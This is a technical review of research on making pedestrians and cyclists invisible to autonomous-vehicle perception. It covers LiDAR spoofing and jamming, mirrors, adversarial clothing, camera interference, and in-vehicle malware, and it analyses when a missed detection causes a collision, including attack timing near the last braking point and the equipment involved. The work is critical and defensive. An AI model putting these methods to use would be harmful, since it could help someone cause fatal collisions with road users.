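Datasets differ in how they label cyclists and their bicycles. Some label a bicycle and a "bicyclist" as separate classes. Others count cyclists as pedestrians, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), and a dataset made for cyclist detection labels a rider and her passenger as one cyclist. A detector trained on one convention will appear to make errors when tested on data that follow another.

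Cyclists are also rare in the data. They account for less than 1% of the labels in the nuScenes collection, according to Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection*. Each labelled frame has on average 20 vehicles and seven pedestrians, and Caesar and colleagues report that the most common class has 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

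Finkbeiner and colleagues ran four nuScenes-trained detectors on LiDAR data recorded from a bicycle in Munich. The detectors often missed cyclists or split one into several objects of different classes, and they mistook poles and vegetation for pedestrians. The best scored 79% on vehicles, 60% on cyclists and 52% on pedestrians. Further training on automatically labelled recordings from the bicycle raised the best scores to 84%, 78% and 71%. This closed much of the gap with vehicles, which suggests that a good part of the weakness comes from training rather than from the small number of LiDAR points. But the test covered only three short scenes, and the sensor was mounted lower than on a car.

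In a similar experiment, *BikeScenes* (Goren and Caesar, 2025) moved a car-trained model to a bicycle in Delft, where it scored 0% on both people and cyclists. This result needs more caution because the model also scored only 12% on cars, which means the change of sensor and viewpoint had broken it as a whole. After retraining, it reached 83% on people and 88% on cyclists. For bicycles without riders, it scored 80% on one part of the 1.3-kilometre route and 27% on another, which shows how much scores for rare classes can depend on a few scenes.

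Geometry probably contributes to the confusion. From behind, a cyclist is about as narrow as a pedestrian. From the side, much of the outline is empty space between tubes about three centimetres thick. At 40 metres, the points in the example are 14 centimetres apart, so the sensor may return a torso, part of a leg and a few scattered points from the wheels. Detectors can also mistake other objects for cyclists. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows a LiDAR-only detector labelling a vehicle on a busy highway as a cyclist. Adding camera models corrected most such errors.

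A cyclist at 18 km/h moves 50 centimetres between tracker results a tenth of a second apart, while the walking woman moves 14. The cyclist is often beside or behind the car, outside the view of a forward-facing camera. Deshmukh and colleagues list behaviours such as weaving across the lane, standing on the pedals to accelerate and riding against the traffic, which change a cyclist's outline or make her next position harder to predict. If she is wrongly labelled a pedestrian, the later software may expect her to move at walking speed.

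### Current scores by class

Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100. The table compares the Waymo Open Dataset results reported in *LitePT* (2025) and *STELLAR* (2026) with those of PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector from 2019, on the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels.

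| Detector | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 63.6 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| *LitePT*, one LiDAR sweep | 71.6 | 76.1 | 71.8 |
| *STELLAR*, four frames | 77.1 | 81.4 | 86.3 |

On these figures, the best current detector does better on pedestrians and cyclists than on vehicles, but the scoring rules differ. In *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026), a predicted box must overlap the true one by 70% for a vehicle but only 50% for a pedestrian or cyclist. Even with the lower threshold, a small box can be off by less distance before it fails. A box 0.5 metres wide fails once it is more than 17 centimetres off to the side, while a box for a car 4.5 metres long can be 79 centimetres off lengthways and still pass. Caesar and colleagues score nuScenes by the distance between centres instead, because a small error can leave a pedestrian's box with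 no overlap at all.

The rules also exclude anyone more than 75 metres away and anyone with no LiDAR points, so failing to detect a person completely hidden behind a van doesn't count as a miss. The ranking was different in a smaller experiment in *STELLAR*, which used part of the same data and a score that also rewards the correct heading. Vehicles scored 81.7, cyclists 78.2 and pedestrians 75.1.

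Detectors are particularly weak at estimating a pedestrian's heading, the direction the person is facing. When heading is taken into account, *LitePT*'s score drops by 6 points for pedestrians but by less than half a point for vehicles. *STELLAR*'s score for pedestrians drops by less than 3 points. Errors in heading matter because the prediction software may use it to judge where a pedestrian will go.

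*STELLAR*, trained on up to 50 million driving examples, improved most on cyclists, beating the previous best result by 6.4 points. Using more than four frames slightly improved results for vehicles and pedestrians but slightly worsened them for cyclists. This may be because a fast, flexible object blurs when software combines its positions over time, but *STELLAR* doesn't test this.

Cameras without LiDAR are much worse at locating people in three dimensions. On the easiest setting of the KITTI benchmark, *StereoDETR* (2025), which uses two cameras, scored 33% on pedestrians and 39% on cyclists. It reports scores of 9% and 4% for an older single-camera method, and attributes the low cyclist score mainly to a shortage of examples. These scores depend on precise position, so a score of 9% doesn't mean that the camera misses 91% of pedestrians. On the simpler task of drawing boxes around objects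 in the image, *PAVE* (2025) found weaker results for bicycles and motorcycles than for cars and people, often because the two-wheelers were far away or partly hidden.

These results suggest that detection performance depends more on the detector, the training data and the conditions for people than it does for cars. Detectors perform worst on people when they are children, at night and when their legs are hidden. The results don't support a general claim that detectors are worse at detecting people than cars.

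### Whether a person is an easier target

Measurements show that people return fewer points and weaker echoes than vehicles, and that detectors often miss some groups of people even without an attack. The implications for an attacker are mostly inferred.

Some of these characteristics help an attacker. If interference removes 20 points at 40 metres, the woman in the example has two left and the car has 49. When a detector's confidence in identifying a child at dusk is already low, a small disturbance is enough to push it below the detection threshold. Radar is also a weaker backup for people than for cars, which usually return a strong echo even when the camera misses them.

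Other differences make the attack harder to sustain. Seen from the car at 40 metres, the woman is 0.7° wide, compared with 2.6° for the rear of a car, and she walks her own width every 0.36 seconds. To use up the car's spare stopping distance, an attacker must hide her continuously for 1.2 seconds, while she moves more than three body widths. In that time the car approaches to within 23 metres of her, and the number of points on her triples.

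A printed pattern 30 centimetres across covers only about nine by nine pixels at 40 metres, so fine detail disappears. On clothing, the pattern also folds as the wearer moves. The back of a van is larger and flatter.

A person is therefore probably easier to hide in a single frame than a car, but harder to keep hidden for long enough to cause a collision. A cyclist riding ahead in the same lane may be easier to keep hidden than a pedestrian, because the cyclist has a similarly narrow outline but stays in nearly the same place in the car's view. Testing this would require running the same attack on a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist at equal distances, with the same driving software.

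## Making a person disappear from sensor data

An attack has removed a person only if the car would otherwise have detected that person. Detectors miss many people anyway, so an experiment has to count misses both with and without the attack. The difference is what the attack achieved:

effect = miss rate under attack − miss rate without attack

The miss rate is the share of frames in which the detector doesn't report the person. Researchers usually publish the miss rate under attack as the "attack success rate", and some don't include the miss rate without the attack for comparison.

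An attack can hide a person from an autonomous vehicle at three points. The sensor may output nothing about them, because their echo never returns or a stronger signal displaces it. Interference may damage the data on the way from the sensor to the computer. Or the data may arrive intact but the detector may fail to recognise a person in them, which is what patterned clothing is designed to cause.

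Where an attack takes effect determines what data the rest of the car can still use. Deleting LiDAR points also removes them from the obstacle points that Autoware passes to its planner, but a pattern that fools a camera's detector leaves those points in place.

### Deleting the LiDAR points

A LiDAR can't easily tell the echo of its own pulse from other light of the same wavelength. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses this weakness together with two ordinary features. By default, many LiDARs record only the strongest echo from each direction. The sensor and the driving software also discard any point that seems very close to the sensor, because such points are often raindrops or reflections from the car's roof. A strong false echo that appears to come from inside this zone displaces the pedestrian's echo, and the software then discards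 the false one too, which leaves a gap in the point cloud.

Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it very hard to place a false echo precisely. An attacker can avoid the need for precise timing by flooding the sensor with pulses, so that scattered false points replace the real ones. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Poster*, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, used this method, which Sato and colleagues liken to jamming.

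Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, needed no light source. They put a mirror between the LiDAR and an object so that the beam never reached the object. When the deflected beam hits the ground, the software registers open road.

| Experiment | Hidden object | Speed of the sensor | Driving software in control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, parked car | Pedestrian walking past, 4 m ahead | 0 | No | No points left while the pedestrian was in the attacked area |
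| Cao and colleagues, small robot | Pedestrian, from 5 m | 0.4 km/h | No | At least 90% of points removed in 95.9% of frames |
| Cao and colleagues, moving car | Traffic cone, from 5 m | About 5 km/h | No | At least 90% of points removed in 92.7% of frames |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Pedestrian, from about 40 m | 35 km/h | No | Undetected in 92.9% of frames |
| Sato and colleagues, road test | Standing pedestrian, from 70 m to 20 m | 60 km/h | No | Undetected in at least 96% of frames |
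| Sato and colleagues, driving test | Inflatable car | About 5 km/h | Yes | The vehicle drove into it |
| Yahia and colleagues, mirror | Traffic cone, 4 m ahead | 0 | No | No points left |

The hidden object differs from row to row, so a high success rate doesn't mean the same thing in each. The best-known figure from *You Can't See Me*, 92.7%, is for hiding a traffic cone, which Cao and colleagues used for safety when a real car was moving. Their tests on people used a parked car and a robot that moved at a fourteenth of walking speed. In the parked-car test, the pedestrian's points disappeared when the pedestrian entered the attacked area, and so did the object that Autoware had formed from them. Both returned when the pedestrian left the area about 17 seconds later.

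Cao and colleagues compared how easily pedestrians and vehicles can be hidden from detectors. They took 100 of each from the KITTI recordings, at distances of 6 to 28 metres, and deleted a steadily wider slice of the point cloud around each one. Deleting all of an object's points took a slice 8° wide for pedestrians and 24° wide for vehicles, but the detectors failed at narrower slices. PointPillars lost pedestrians at 2° and vehicles at 6°, and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, lost them at 3° and 15°.

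This supports the view that a person is easier to hide in a single frame. But the researchers edited recordings instead of attacking a sensor, and single frames don't show whether the attack could keep a walking person hidden.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. Without an attack, the three detected 73%, 80% and 63% of the pedestrians. With a 4° slice missing from the LiDAR data, each detected 4%, although the camera images were unchanged. Autoware missed pedestrians because it confirmed an object only if the LiDAR and camera detections overlapped by at least half, so it didn't confirm a person whom only the camera had detected.

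Cao and colleagues then simulated the attack on a car driven by Apollo as it approached a pedestrian or a stationary car on a crosswalk. With the obstacle hidden, the car accelerated to its set speed of 32 km/h instead of slowing, and it could hit the obstacle even if the attack covered only 40% of the drive. The simulation assumed that the laser removed every point in the attacked area, which the physical tests didn't always achieve.

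In 2022, the attack worked at up to 10 metres from the sensor, and less well in daylight than at night. By 2025, Sato and colleagues could attack a LiDAR from 110 metres away. In their road test, a human drove an ordinary car with the sensor on its roof along a closed private road, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A real person stood two metres to the side of the lane.

During the attack at 60 km/h, the detector missed the person in every frame between 70 and 30 metres, and in 96% of frames between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, it detected the person in every frame between 40 and 10 metres, so the attack caused almost all of the misses between 30 and 20 metres. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less successful.

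At 60 km/h, the car travels from 70 metres to 20 in three seconds. With the half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² assumed earlier, it needs about 31 metres to stop. If it first detected someone in its path at 20 metres, it would still be doing about 42 km/h when it reached them. However, the 96% figure is based on few frames. A LiDAR that sweeps ten times a second makes about six sweeps while the car covers 10 metres at this speed, or 24 over four runs, so 96% means that the detector found the person in about one sweep.

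The 2024 trials had already produced similar results at lower speeds. Suzuki and colleagues reported that the detector missed the pedestrian in 94.4% of frames at 10 km/h and 92.9% at 35 km/h, but they gave no miss rate without the attack. In *Demo*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) described a run at 35 km/h in which a person stayed undetected as the car approached from 40 metres to 10. That also takes about three seconds, and at 10 metres the car is too close to stop under the same assumptions.

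It is less clear how many points an attacker has to remove. At 35 km/h, Suzuki and colleagues deleted all of the pedestrian's points in only 70% of frames, but the detector missed the pedestrian in far more than 70%. Sato and colleagues judged that at least 95% of the points had to be removed for the detector to fail completely, which would leave at most one of the about 22 points returned by the woman at 40 metres.

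**A better-protected sensor.** Some LiDARs mark their own pulses so that they can reject others, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to one of these sensors and repeated the road test with a different detector. Here the comparison without an attack changes the result considerably:

| Distance at 60 km/h | Missed under attack | Missed without attack | Effect |
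|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% | 40 points |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% | None |

At 20 to 30 metres, where the car most needs to detect the person, the attack made no measurable difference, but the detector missed the person in half of the frames even without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at close range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to register the LiDAR's signal, and they expect that better equipment would fix this.

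Software drove the vehicle in only one of the removal experiments in the table. Sato and colleagues placed an inflatable car the size of an SUV in the path of a small electric development vehicle running an older version of Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at about 5 km/h during the attack.

This system-level effect is strong evidence that deleting LiDAR points can cause a collision, but not evidence of one at 60 km/h or with a person. The vehicle used a different, older LiDAR from those in the road tests, and its detector simply grouped neighbouring points into objects. Sato and colleagues said their test site ruled out a faster run, but they argue that the two tests together show a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. That inference is reasonable for a car that relies on one LiDAR, but much less certain for a robotaxi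 with several LiDARs, cameras and radars.

Sato and colleagues answer some of these doubts. They point out that an attacker could use several devices against several LiDARs, but may not need to, because manufacturers tend to avoid having two LiDARs scan the same area. Their system works only on flat, straight roads, but those are mostly the roads where cars drive fast. In the slides for their conference talk, they put the cost of the equipment at about $12,300 and acknowledge that building the system takes a lot of engineering work. They saw no major technical obstacle to using it on a public road. Before publication, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

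None of these studies tried to hide a walking person from a moving car, which seems the biggest gap for pedestrians. In the tests with a fast car, the person stood still beside the lane, and in the test with a walking person, the car was parked. To hide someone crossing the road, an attacker would have to track both the car and the pedestrian at once.

The mirror attack is cheap and needs no electronics, but the evidence that it could hide a person is weaker. The cone in the test was 50 centimetres tall and stood still in front of a stationary car. An adult is more than three times as tall and would soon walk out from behind the mirror. Other sensors may also detect the mirror as an object in the road. Yahia and colleagues did let Autoware drive a car at 8 km/h, but only to test whether mirrors could create false obstacles.

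Yahia and colleagues kept speeds low for safety and tested only in clear, dry weather. They leave faster driving and bad weather to future work. They argue that the attack is serious mainly because it replaces the cone with plausible data. Autoware marked the cone's position as free space, and software that looks for gaps in the point cloud could miss the attack.

### Patterns that fool the detector

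The designer of an adversarial clothing pattern adjusts it by repeated calculation until the detector's confidence score for the wearer falls below the detection threshold. The calculation has to cover many poses, distances and viewing angles, because a pattern that works on only one photograph is useless on a moving person.

Researchers applied this method to ordinary cameras for several years before turning to event cameras. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 patch that looks like a natural image and 2023 clothing with natural-looking textures. In most such studies, researchers test whether a detector misses the wearer, not whether a car hits them.

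A camera that registers only changes in brightness is little affected by colour, so the pattern has to work through the brightness changes it causes as the wearer moves. Lin and colleagues had full access to the detector, which was trained on driving data. They optimised the pattern on simulated people, then printed it on paper and made it into clothes. Volunteers wore the clothes in front of a fixed camera.

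With the confidence threshold at 0.25, the detector missed the person wearing the pattern in 74.3% of short sequences indoors and 46.0% outdoors. Indoors, it failed in 4.3% of sequences with one set of ordinary clothes and in none with another, so the pattern clearly worked there. Lin and colleagues didn't report an outdoor comparison with ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how much of the 46.0% was due to the pattern rather than the more difficult scene. They still consider the outdoor figure high, and attribute the drop from indoors to busier backgrounds and changing light.

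The result depends heavily on the detector's confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the failure rate fell to 37.9% indoors and 21.6% outdoors, and at 0.01 it fell to about 2% and 1%. In most cases, the pattern lowered the detector's confidence but did not eliminate it. A lower threshold would catch more of these people but also produce more false alarms.

This experiment is far from showing that a car would fail to brake. The camera stood still, so the moving person produced most of the events. That wouldn't be the case on a moving car, and the test doesn't show whether the pattern would work better or worse there. The attack also needs the wearer's cooperation. Lin and colleagues present the work mainly as a basis for better defences, and plan to test clothing with more realistic designs than black and white blocks.

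### Images damaged on the way to the computer

A camera sends its image to the computer row by row. Each pixel on a typical colour sensor records only red, green or blue light, in a pattern that alternates between rows, and the computer uses that pattern to work out the full colours. Electromagnetic interference can make some rows go missing. The computer then misreads the colours of other rows, and coloured strips appear across the picture.

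Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, studied how these strips affect detectors. The paper opens with a diagram in which interference hides a motorbike from an automated car, but they didn't measure this danger in their experiments. For the driving scenes, they used three models trained to detect only cars, buses, lorries and trains, and scored all four as a single class. These models wouldn't have reported a pedestrian, cyclist or motorbike even in an undamaged image.

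Liao and colleagues tested how the strips affect a detector by dividing 10,000 street images into four groups, leaving one undamaged and adding mild, moderate or severe simulated strips to the others. On city streets, average precision for vehicles fell by 10% with mild interference and 59% with severe. On highways, it fell by 22% and 71%. They suggest that models trained on cluttered city scenes learn to use finer details, which makes them harder to disrupt there. If the same were true for detecting people, pedestrians would be somewhat better protected in cities, where they mostly walk, but the experiment can't confirm that.

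The main weakness is that the interference in the driving scenes was simulated, because, as Liao and colleagues explain, real attack images are difficult and expensive to collect. They compared the simulation with real interference on 100 everyday photographs and found no statistically significant difference in how much the detectors' scores dropped. This gives some reassurance about the average effect, but it does not show that there is no difference. They also cite earlier studies in which real interference hid objects and created false ones, and one in which the attack worked on a car's camera while it was operating, using a device close to the camera.

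A strip spans the full width of the image, so this interference doesn't naturally single out one person. Breaking into the car and altering the camera feed directly would give an attacker more control, but that requires inside access.

### Thermal cameras and radar

Attacks on thermal cameras work much like patterned clothing, except that the pattern consists of warm and cool areas. Chi and colleagues' survey includes two studies in which the pedestrian had to wear or carry something. Lin and colleagues cite further work from 2021 to 2023, including clothing meant to hide its wearer from infrared detectors at several angles. These studies make it plausible that a willing person could avoid detection by a thermal camera.

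With radar, interference could in principle hide a person without their cooperation, and people would probably disappear before cars do. Suppose a radar can detect a car at 150 metres and, as in the earlier example, a person at about a third of that distance, or 47 metres. By the same fourth-power rule, interference that raises the background noise sixteenfold halves both distances. The radar would still detect the car at 75 metres, but the person only at 24, barely more than the 23 metres that the car in the earlier example needs to stop from 50 km/h.

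That is a calculation, not an experimental result. The experiments with people described here attacked LiDARs and cameras, and none tested whether a person could disappear from a car's radar. None tested a car whose radar worked normally while its LiDAR was under attack either, which is the situation a robotaxi would most likely face.

### No tests on cyclists

None of these experiments used a cyclist as the target. Other researchers may have run such a test, but the main LiDAR, camera and interference studies don't show whether the attacks would hide a cyclist. Cao and colleagues could have provided some evidence with little extra work, because the KITTI recordings they edited also label cyclists.

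The results for pedestrians apply only partly to cyclists. Seen from behind, a cyclist is about as wide as a pedestrian, so an attacker would probably have to delete a similar slice of the point cloud. Seen from the side at 15 metres, a bicycle 1.8 metres long spans about 7°, compared with about 2° for a pedestrian. A crossing cyclist also moves much faster than someone walking, and the people in the high-speed tests were stationary.

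Clothing is even harder to judge. A pattern on a cyclist's clothes would fold differently from one on an upright body because the cyclist leans forward. The bicycle would carry no pattern, so a detector that missed the rider might still report the bicycle. Whether the car then slowed would depend on how its software treats a bicycle with no apparent rider.

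## When a missed person becomes a collision

An attack that hides a pedestrian from a detector hurts her only if the car then fails to brake in time. That depends on whether the tracker loses her, whether the other sensors detect her, and how far away the car is when it detects her again.

### Why most missed detections change nothing

A typical tracker needs several detections in a row to start a track. Suppose it deletes one after R consecutive misses, and an attack makes the detector miss the pedestrian in a share p of frames, at random. The chance that it misses her in all of R given frames is

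p^R

If R is 6, a miss rate of 60% gives about a 5% chance of six misses in a row, and a miss rate of 98% gives 89%. An attack can therefore make the detector miss the person in most frames and still leave the track in place. But real misses aren't independent. A posture or viewing angle that causes a miss lasts for many frames, so long gaps are more common than the formula implies.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea in their rules for tracing errors through a car. They class an attack as intermittent if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, and under their rules an error can lead to a collision only if it takes effect close to the car. The rules also depend on sensor fusion. They assume that the car relies on cameras alone when they trace a camera patch to a collision, and that LiDAR outweighs the other sensors when they trace LiDAR spoofing to one.

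In a car with several sensors, one sensor's correct detection can override another's miss only if the fusion rule allows it. Autoware's rule did not in Cao and colleagues' test.

Timing matters as much as either. The car in the earlier example can still stop if an attack hides the woman only while the car is between 40 and 30 metres from her. If the attack lasts until the car is less than 23 metres away, it is too late to brake and the car will hit her. If the car has already begun to brake by then, the attacker can only stop it braking by making it lose a pedestrian it is already tracking.

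When a car briefly loses track of an object, its braking can be delayed by longer than the object was missing. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated cars following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A similar delay would use up half of the 1.2 seconds the car in the example has to spare.

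### Stop signs and T-shirts

Researchers had tested many patterns for hiding objects on detectors before anyone measured what they did to a whole car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, set out to do this for stop signs. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues whose simulated clothing pattern made a car speed up.)

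The researchers printed full-size signs with three published attack patterns and filmed them as a driver would see them, from 45 metres away down to 4. They ran four detectors on the video and recorded how often each detected the sign at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted the simulator's detections at the rates they had measured. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, an open driver-assistance system.

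Across the five pairings of pattern and detector, the detectors missed the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, about 45% on average. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 40, 48 and 56 km/h. At 48 km/h, it needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker never dropped the sign.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers count success. YOLOv2, a camera detector from 2017, had the highest miss rate, 71%. But it detected nothing beyond 20 metres even when the sign was unaltered, which is a miss rate of 66% by the same measure, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

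The 0% result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 56 km/h with one of the existing patterns and several tracker settings. With braking of 6 m/s², the car always stopped. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% to 50% of runs. Gentler braking lengthens the braking distance from about 20 metres to about 36, so the car must start braking farther from the sign, where the sign is smaller in the image and the detector is easier to fool.

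They then redesigned the patterns to work best at the distances that determine whether the car can stop, instead of treating all distances alike. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points on average.

In their last test, they took an existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer from camera detectors, redesigned it on the same principle and measured detection rates on real video of people. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the existing shirt and then with the redesigned one.

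| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 48 km/h | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 56 km/h | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

Overall, the car hit the pedestrian in 42 of 90 runs with the existing shirt (47%) and 74 of 90 with the redesigned one (82%). With the existing shirt, collisions rose from 2 of 30 runs at 40 km/h to 24 of 30 at 56 km/h.

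Each cell of the table comes from only ten runs. If a cell shows no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 30%, and if it shows five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The pattern across the cells is more reliable than any single cell.

A more serious problem is that the pedestrian test has no baseline without an attack. For stop signs, Wang and colleagues kept only the settings in which the car always stopped when the sign was unaltered. Their comparison leaves out YOLOv2 at both higher speeds, which suggests that the car sometimes ran unaltered signs in those settings, although another of their tables puts that rate at 0%. Those are also the settings in which both shirts led to a collision every time. Excluding YOLOv2 lowers the existing shirt's collision rate to 33%, while the redesigned shirt's stays at 82%. Even these figures may include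 collisions that would have happened with a plain shirt.

The detectors are also old, with the newest, YOLOv5, dating from 2020. The simulated car had no LiDAR to check the camera against. The designers of the shirts knew everything about the detector, and no altered image passed through the simulated car's camera. The simulation also deleted detections independently of one another, whereas real misses cluster, which would make a broken track more likely at the same miss rate. Wang and colleagues say the effect on real cars remains unclear and suggest that a LiDAR check would make such attacks harder.

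The results of 0% for signs and 47% for people do not show that people are easier to hide, because the patterns came from different studies and only the sign test confirmed that the car would otherwise have stopped. The pedestrian result does show that a printed pattern can affect enough frames, at the distances that matter, to defeat a tracker.

### Altered camera images on Apollo

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied malware inside the car that read the live camera feed, waited for a moment when an error would be dangerous and then slightly altered the images. They tested it on Apollo 5.0 in a simulator, with two cameras and one LiDAR. The malware altered only a camera feed, so the LiDAR data stayed correct.

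In the "disappear" attack, the car lost track of a person or vehicle. In the "move out" attack, it still tracked the object but wrongly estimated that the object was leaving the lane. Either error could keep the car from braking.

The pedestrian in these tests crossed the road illegally in front of a car travelling at 45 km/h. Without an attack, the car normally stopped more than 10 metres away. The other vehicle drove ahead of the car in the same lane at 25 km/h. Without an attack, the car approached at up to 40 km/h, slowed to match its speed and then stayed 20 metres behind.

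| Attack | Object | Altered frames (median) | Runs ending in a crash | Crashes with random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappear | Pedestrian crossing | 14 | 119 of 144 (82.6%) | 10.4% |
| Disappear | Vehicle ahead | 48 | 32 of 101 (31.7%) | 4.4% |
| Move out | Pedestrian crossing | 32 | 116 of 138 (84.1%) | 3.5% |
| Move out | Vehicle ahead | 65 | 32 of 185 (17.3%) | 2.8% |

The paper's headline comparison is between crash rates of 84.1% for pedestrians in the "move out" attack and 31.7% for vehicles in the "disappear" attack. In the "disappear" attack, the rates were 82.6% for pedestrians and 31.7% for vehicles. In the "move out" attack, they were 84.1% and 17.3%, a wider gap than in the headline comparison. Across both attacks, 83% of pedestrian runs and 22% of vehicle runs ended in a crash.

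The word "crash" also needs care. Jha and colleagues define a safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. They counted a crash whenever δ fell below 4 metres, because the simulator halts runs at closer distances. A car that would have stopped 3 metres short therefore counts as having crashed, and so does one that could have avoided the pedestrian by braking harder than is comfortable. The figures probably include some near misses. They also don't give impact speeds, so they can't show how many of the pedestrians would have died.

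The last column of the table supports the idea of a last braking point. Jha and colleagues repeated the attacks but started them at random moments and let them last between 15 and 85 frames. Crashes with pedestrians fell from over 80% to 10.4% and 3.5%, even though most of these attacks lasted longer than the 14 frames that had been enough at the right moment. In another 131 runs, the targeted object and type of attack were also random, and the malware caused no crashes.

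### Whether pedestrians are easier targets

Jha and colleagues conclude that Apollo's perception is less robust for pedestrians than for vehicles. They explain that its LiDAR detector can detect vehicles from farther away than people. When the camera detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR detector doesn't, the fusion program delays adding the pedestrian to the car's model of its surroundings. The LiDAR can therefore correct a false camera image of a vehicle sooner than one of a person.

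This explanation is plausible, given how few laser points a person returns. But the experiment can't confirm it, because the pedestrian crossed the car's path, whereas the other vehicle drove ahead of it in the same direction, so the two cases differed in closing speed as well as type of object.

Closing speed could account for most of the difference in altered frames, because the two attacks look much more alike when measured by distance closed. The camera recorded 15 frames a second, so the 14 frames for the pedestrian last 0.93 seconds. A car at 45 km/h closes about 12 metres in that time, since a pedestrian walking across the road isn't moving away from it. The 48 frames for the vehicle last 3.2 seconds. The car was gaining on the vehicle by at most 15 km/h in the normal run, or 20 km/h if the attack let the car speed up to 45 km/h, so it closed the gap by at most 13 to 18 metres.

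The results for the "move out" attack follow the same pattern. The 32 frames for the pedestrian correspond to about 27 metres of closing distance, and the 65 frames for the vehicle to at most 18 to 24 metres, so by this measure the pedestrian was slightly harder to attack.

Closing speed also affects what happens once the attack ends. With the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking used earlier, a car at 45 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop for a pedestrian. To avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, it only has to slow by 15 to 20 km/h, the difference in their speeds, which takes 4 to 5 metres of the gap. The car also began with more room behind the vehicle than it normally left in front of the pedestrian. These differences would produce more crashes in the crossing scenario even if Apollo detected people and vehicles equally well.

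The crossing scenario is in some ways harder for the attacker. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second clears a lane 3.5 metres wide in 2.5 seconds, so if the attack is badly timed, the car may pass safely behind her, whereas a vehicle ahead stays in the car's path. This may partly explain why randomly timed attacks produced much smaller differences between pedestrians and vehicles, though there were too few of those crashes for a firm conclusion.

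Crossing conflicts are harder for cars even without an attack. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated a program that decides when to brake in an emergency. The program failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions (0.05%) when a vehicle ahead braked, but in 24.2% of 34,663 when something crossed the car's path. Size also matters, because a pedestrian 0.4 metres wide triggers the program's late-braking rule only when the gap is already small.

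A matched experiment would separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. It needs at least four conditions:

| | Crossing the car's path | Moving ahead in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Pedestrian at walking speed | Pedestrian figure at 25 km/h |
| Vehicle | Small car at walking speed | The same car at 25 km/h |

A simulator can produce a pedestrian moving at 25 km/h, which is unrealistic but would isolate the effect of the object. A cyclist at the same speed would be a realistic fifth condition. Every run should start at the same distance and speed, and the attack should begin at the same time before impact and alter the same number of frames. A difference in crash rates mainly between the rows would be caused by the type of object, and one mainly between the columns by the direction of movement.

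Each run would also need a matching run without the attack. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used a similar design to test a driving model for faults, pairing each scene with one that was identical except for the missing obstacle. Distinguishing a crash rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 runs per condition. The researchers should record actual contact and impact speed instead of using a 4-metre margin.

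### Newer driving software

Jha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what its sensors record next. More recent closed-loop attacks mostly hide vehicles, disturb whole images or measure something other than collisions. None of the studies below hides a crossing pedestrian from a complete modern driving stack and counts how often the car hits them, so there is no direct evidence on whether the older rates of 47% and over 80% still hold or have fallen.

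The closest recent test, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), used vision-language models, which take in camera images and then describe the scene and recommend an action in words. The researchers simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 30 km/h as a pedestrian crossed, with a printed pattern beside the road. They attacked three models without access to the models' internals.

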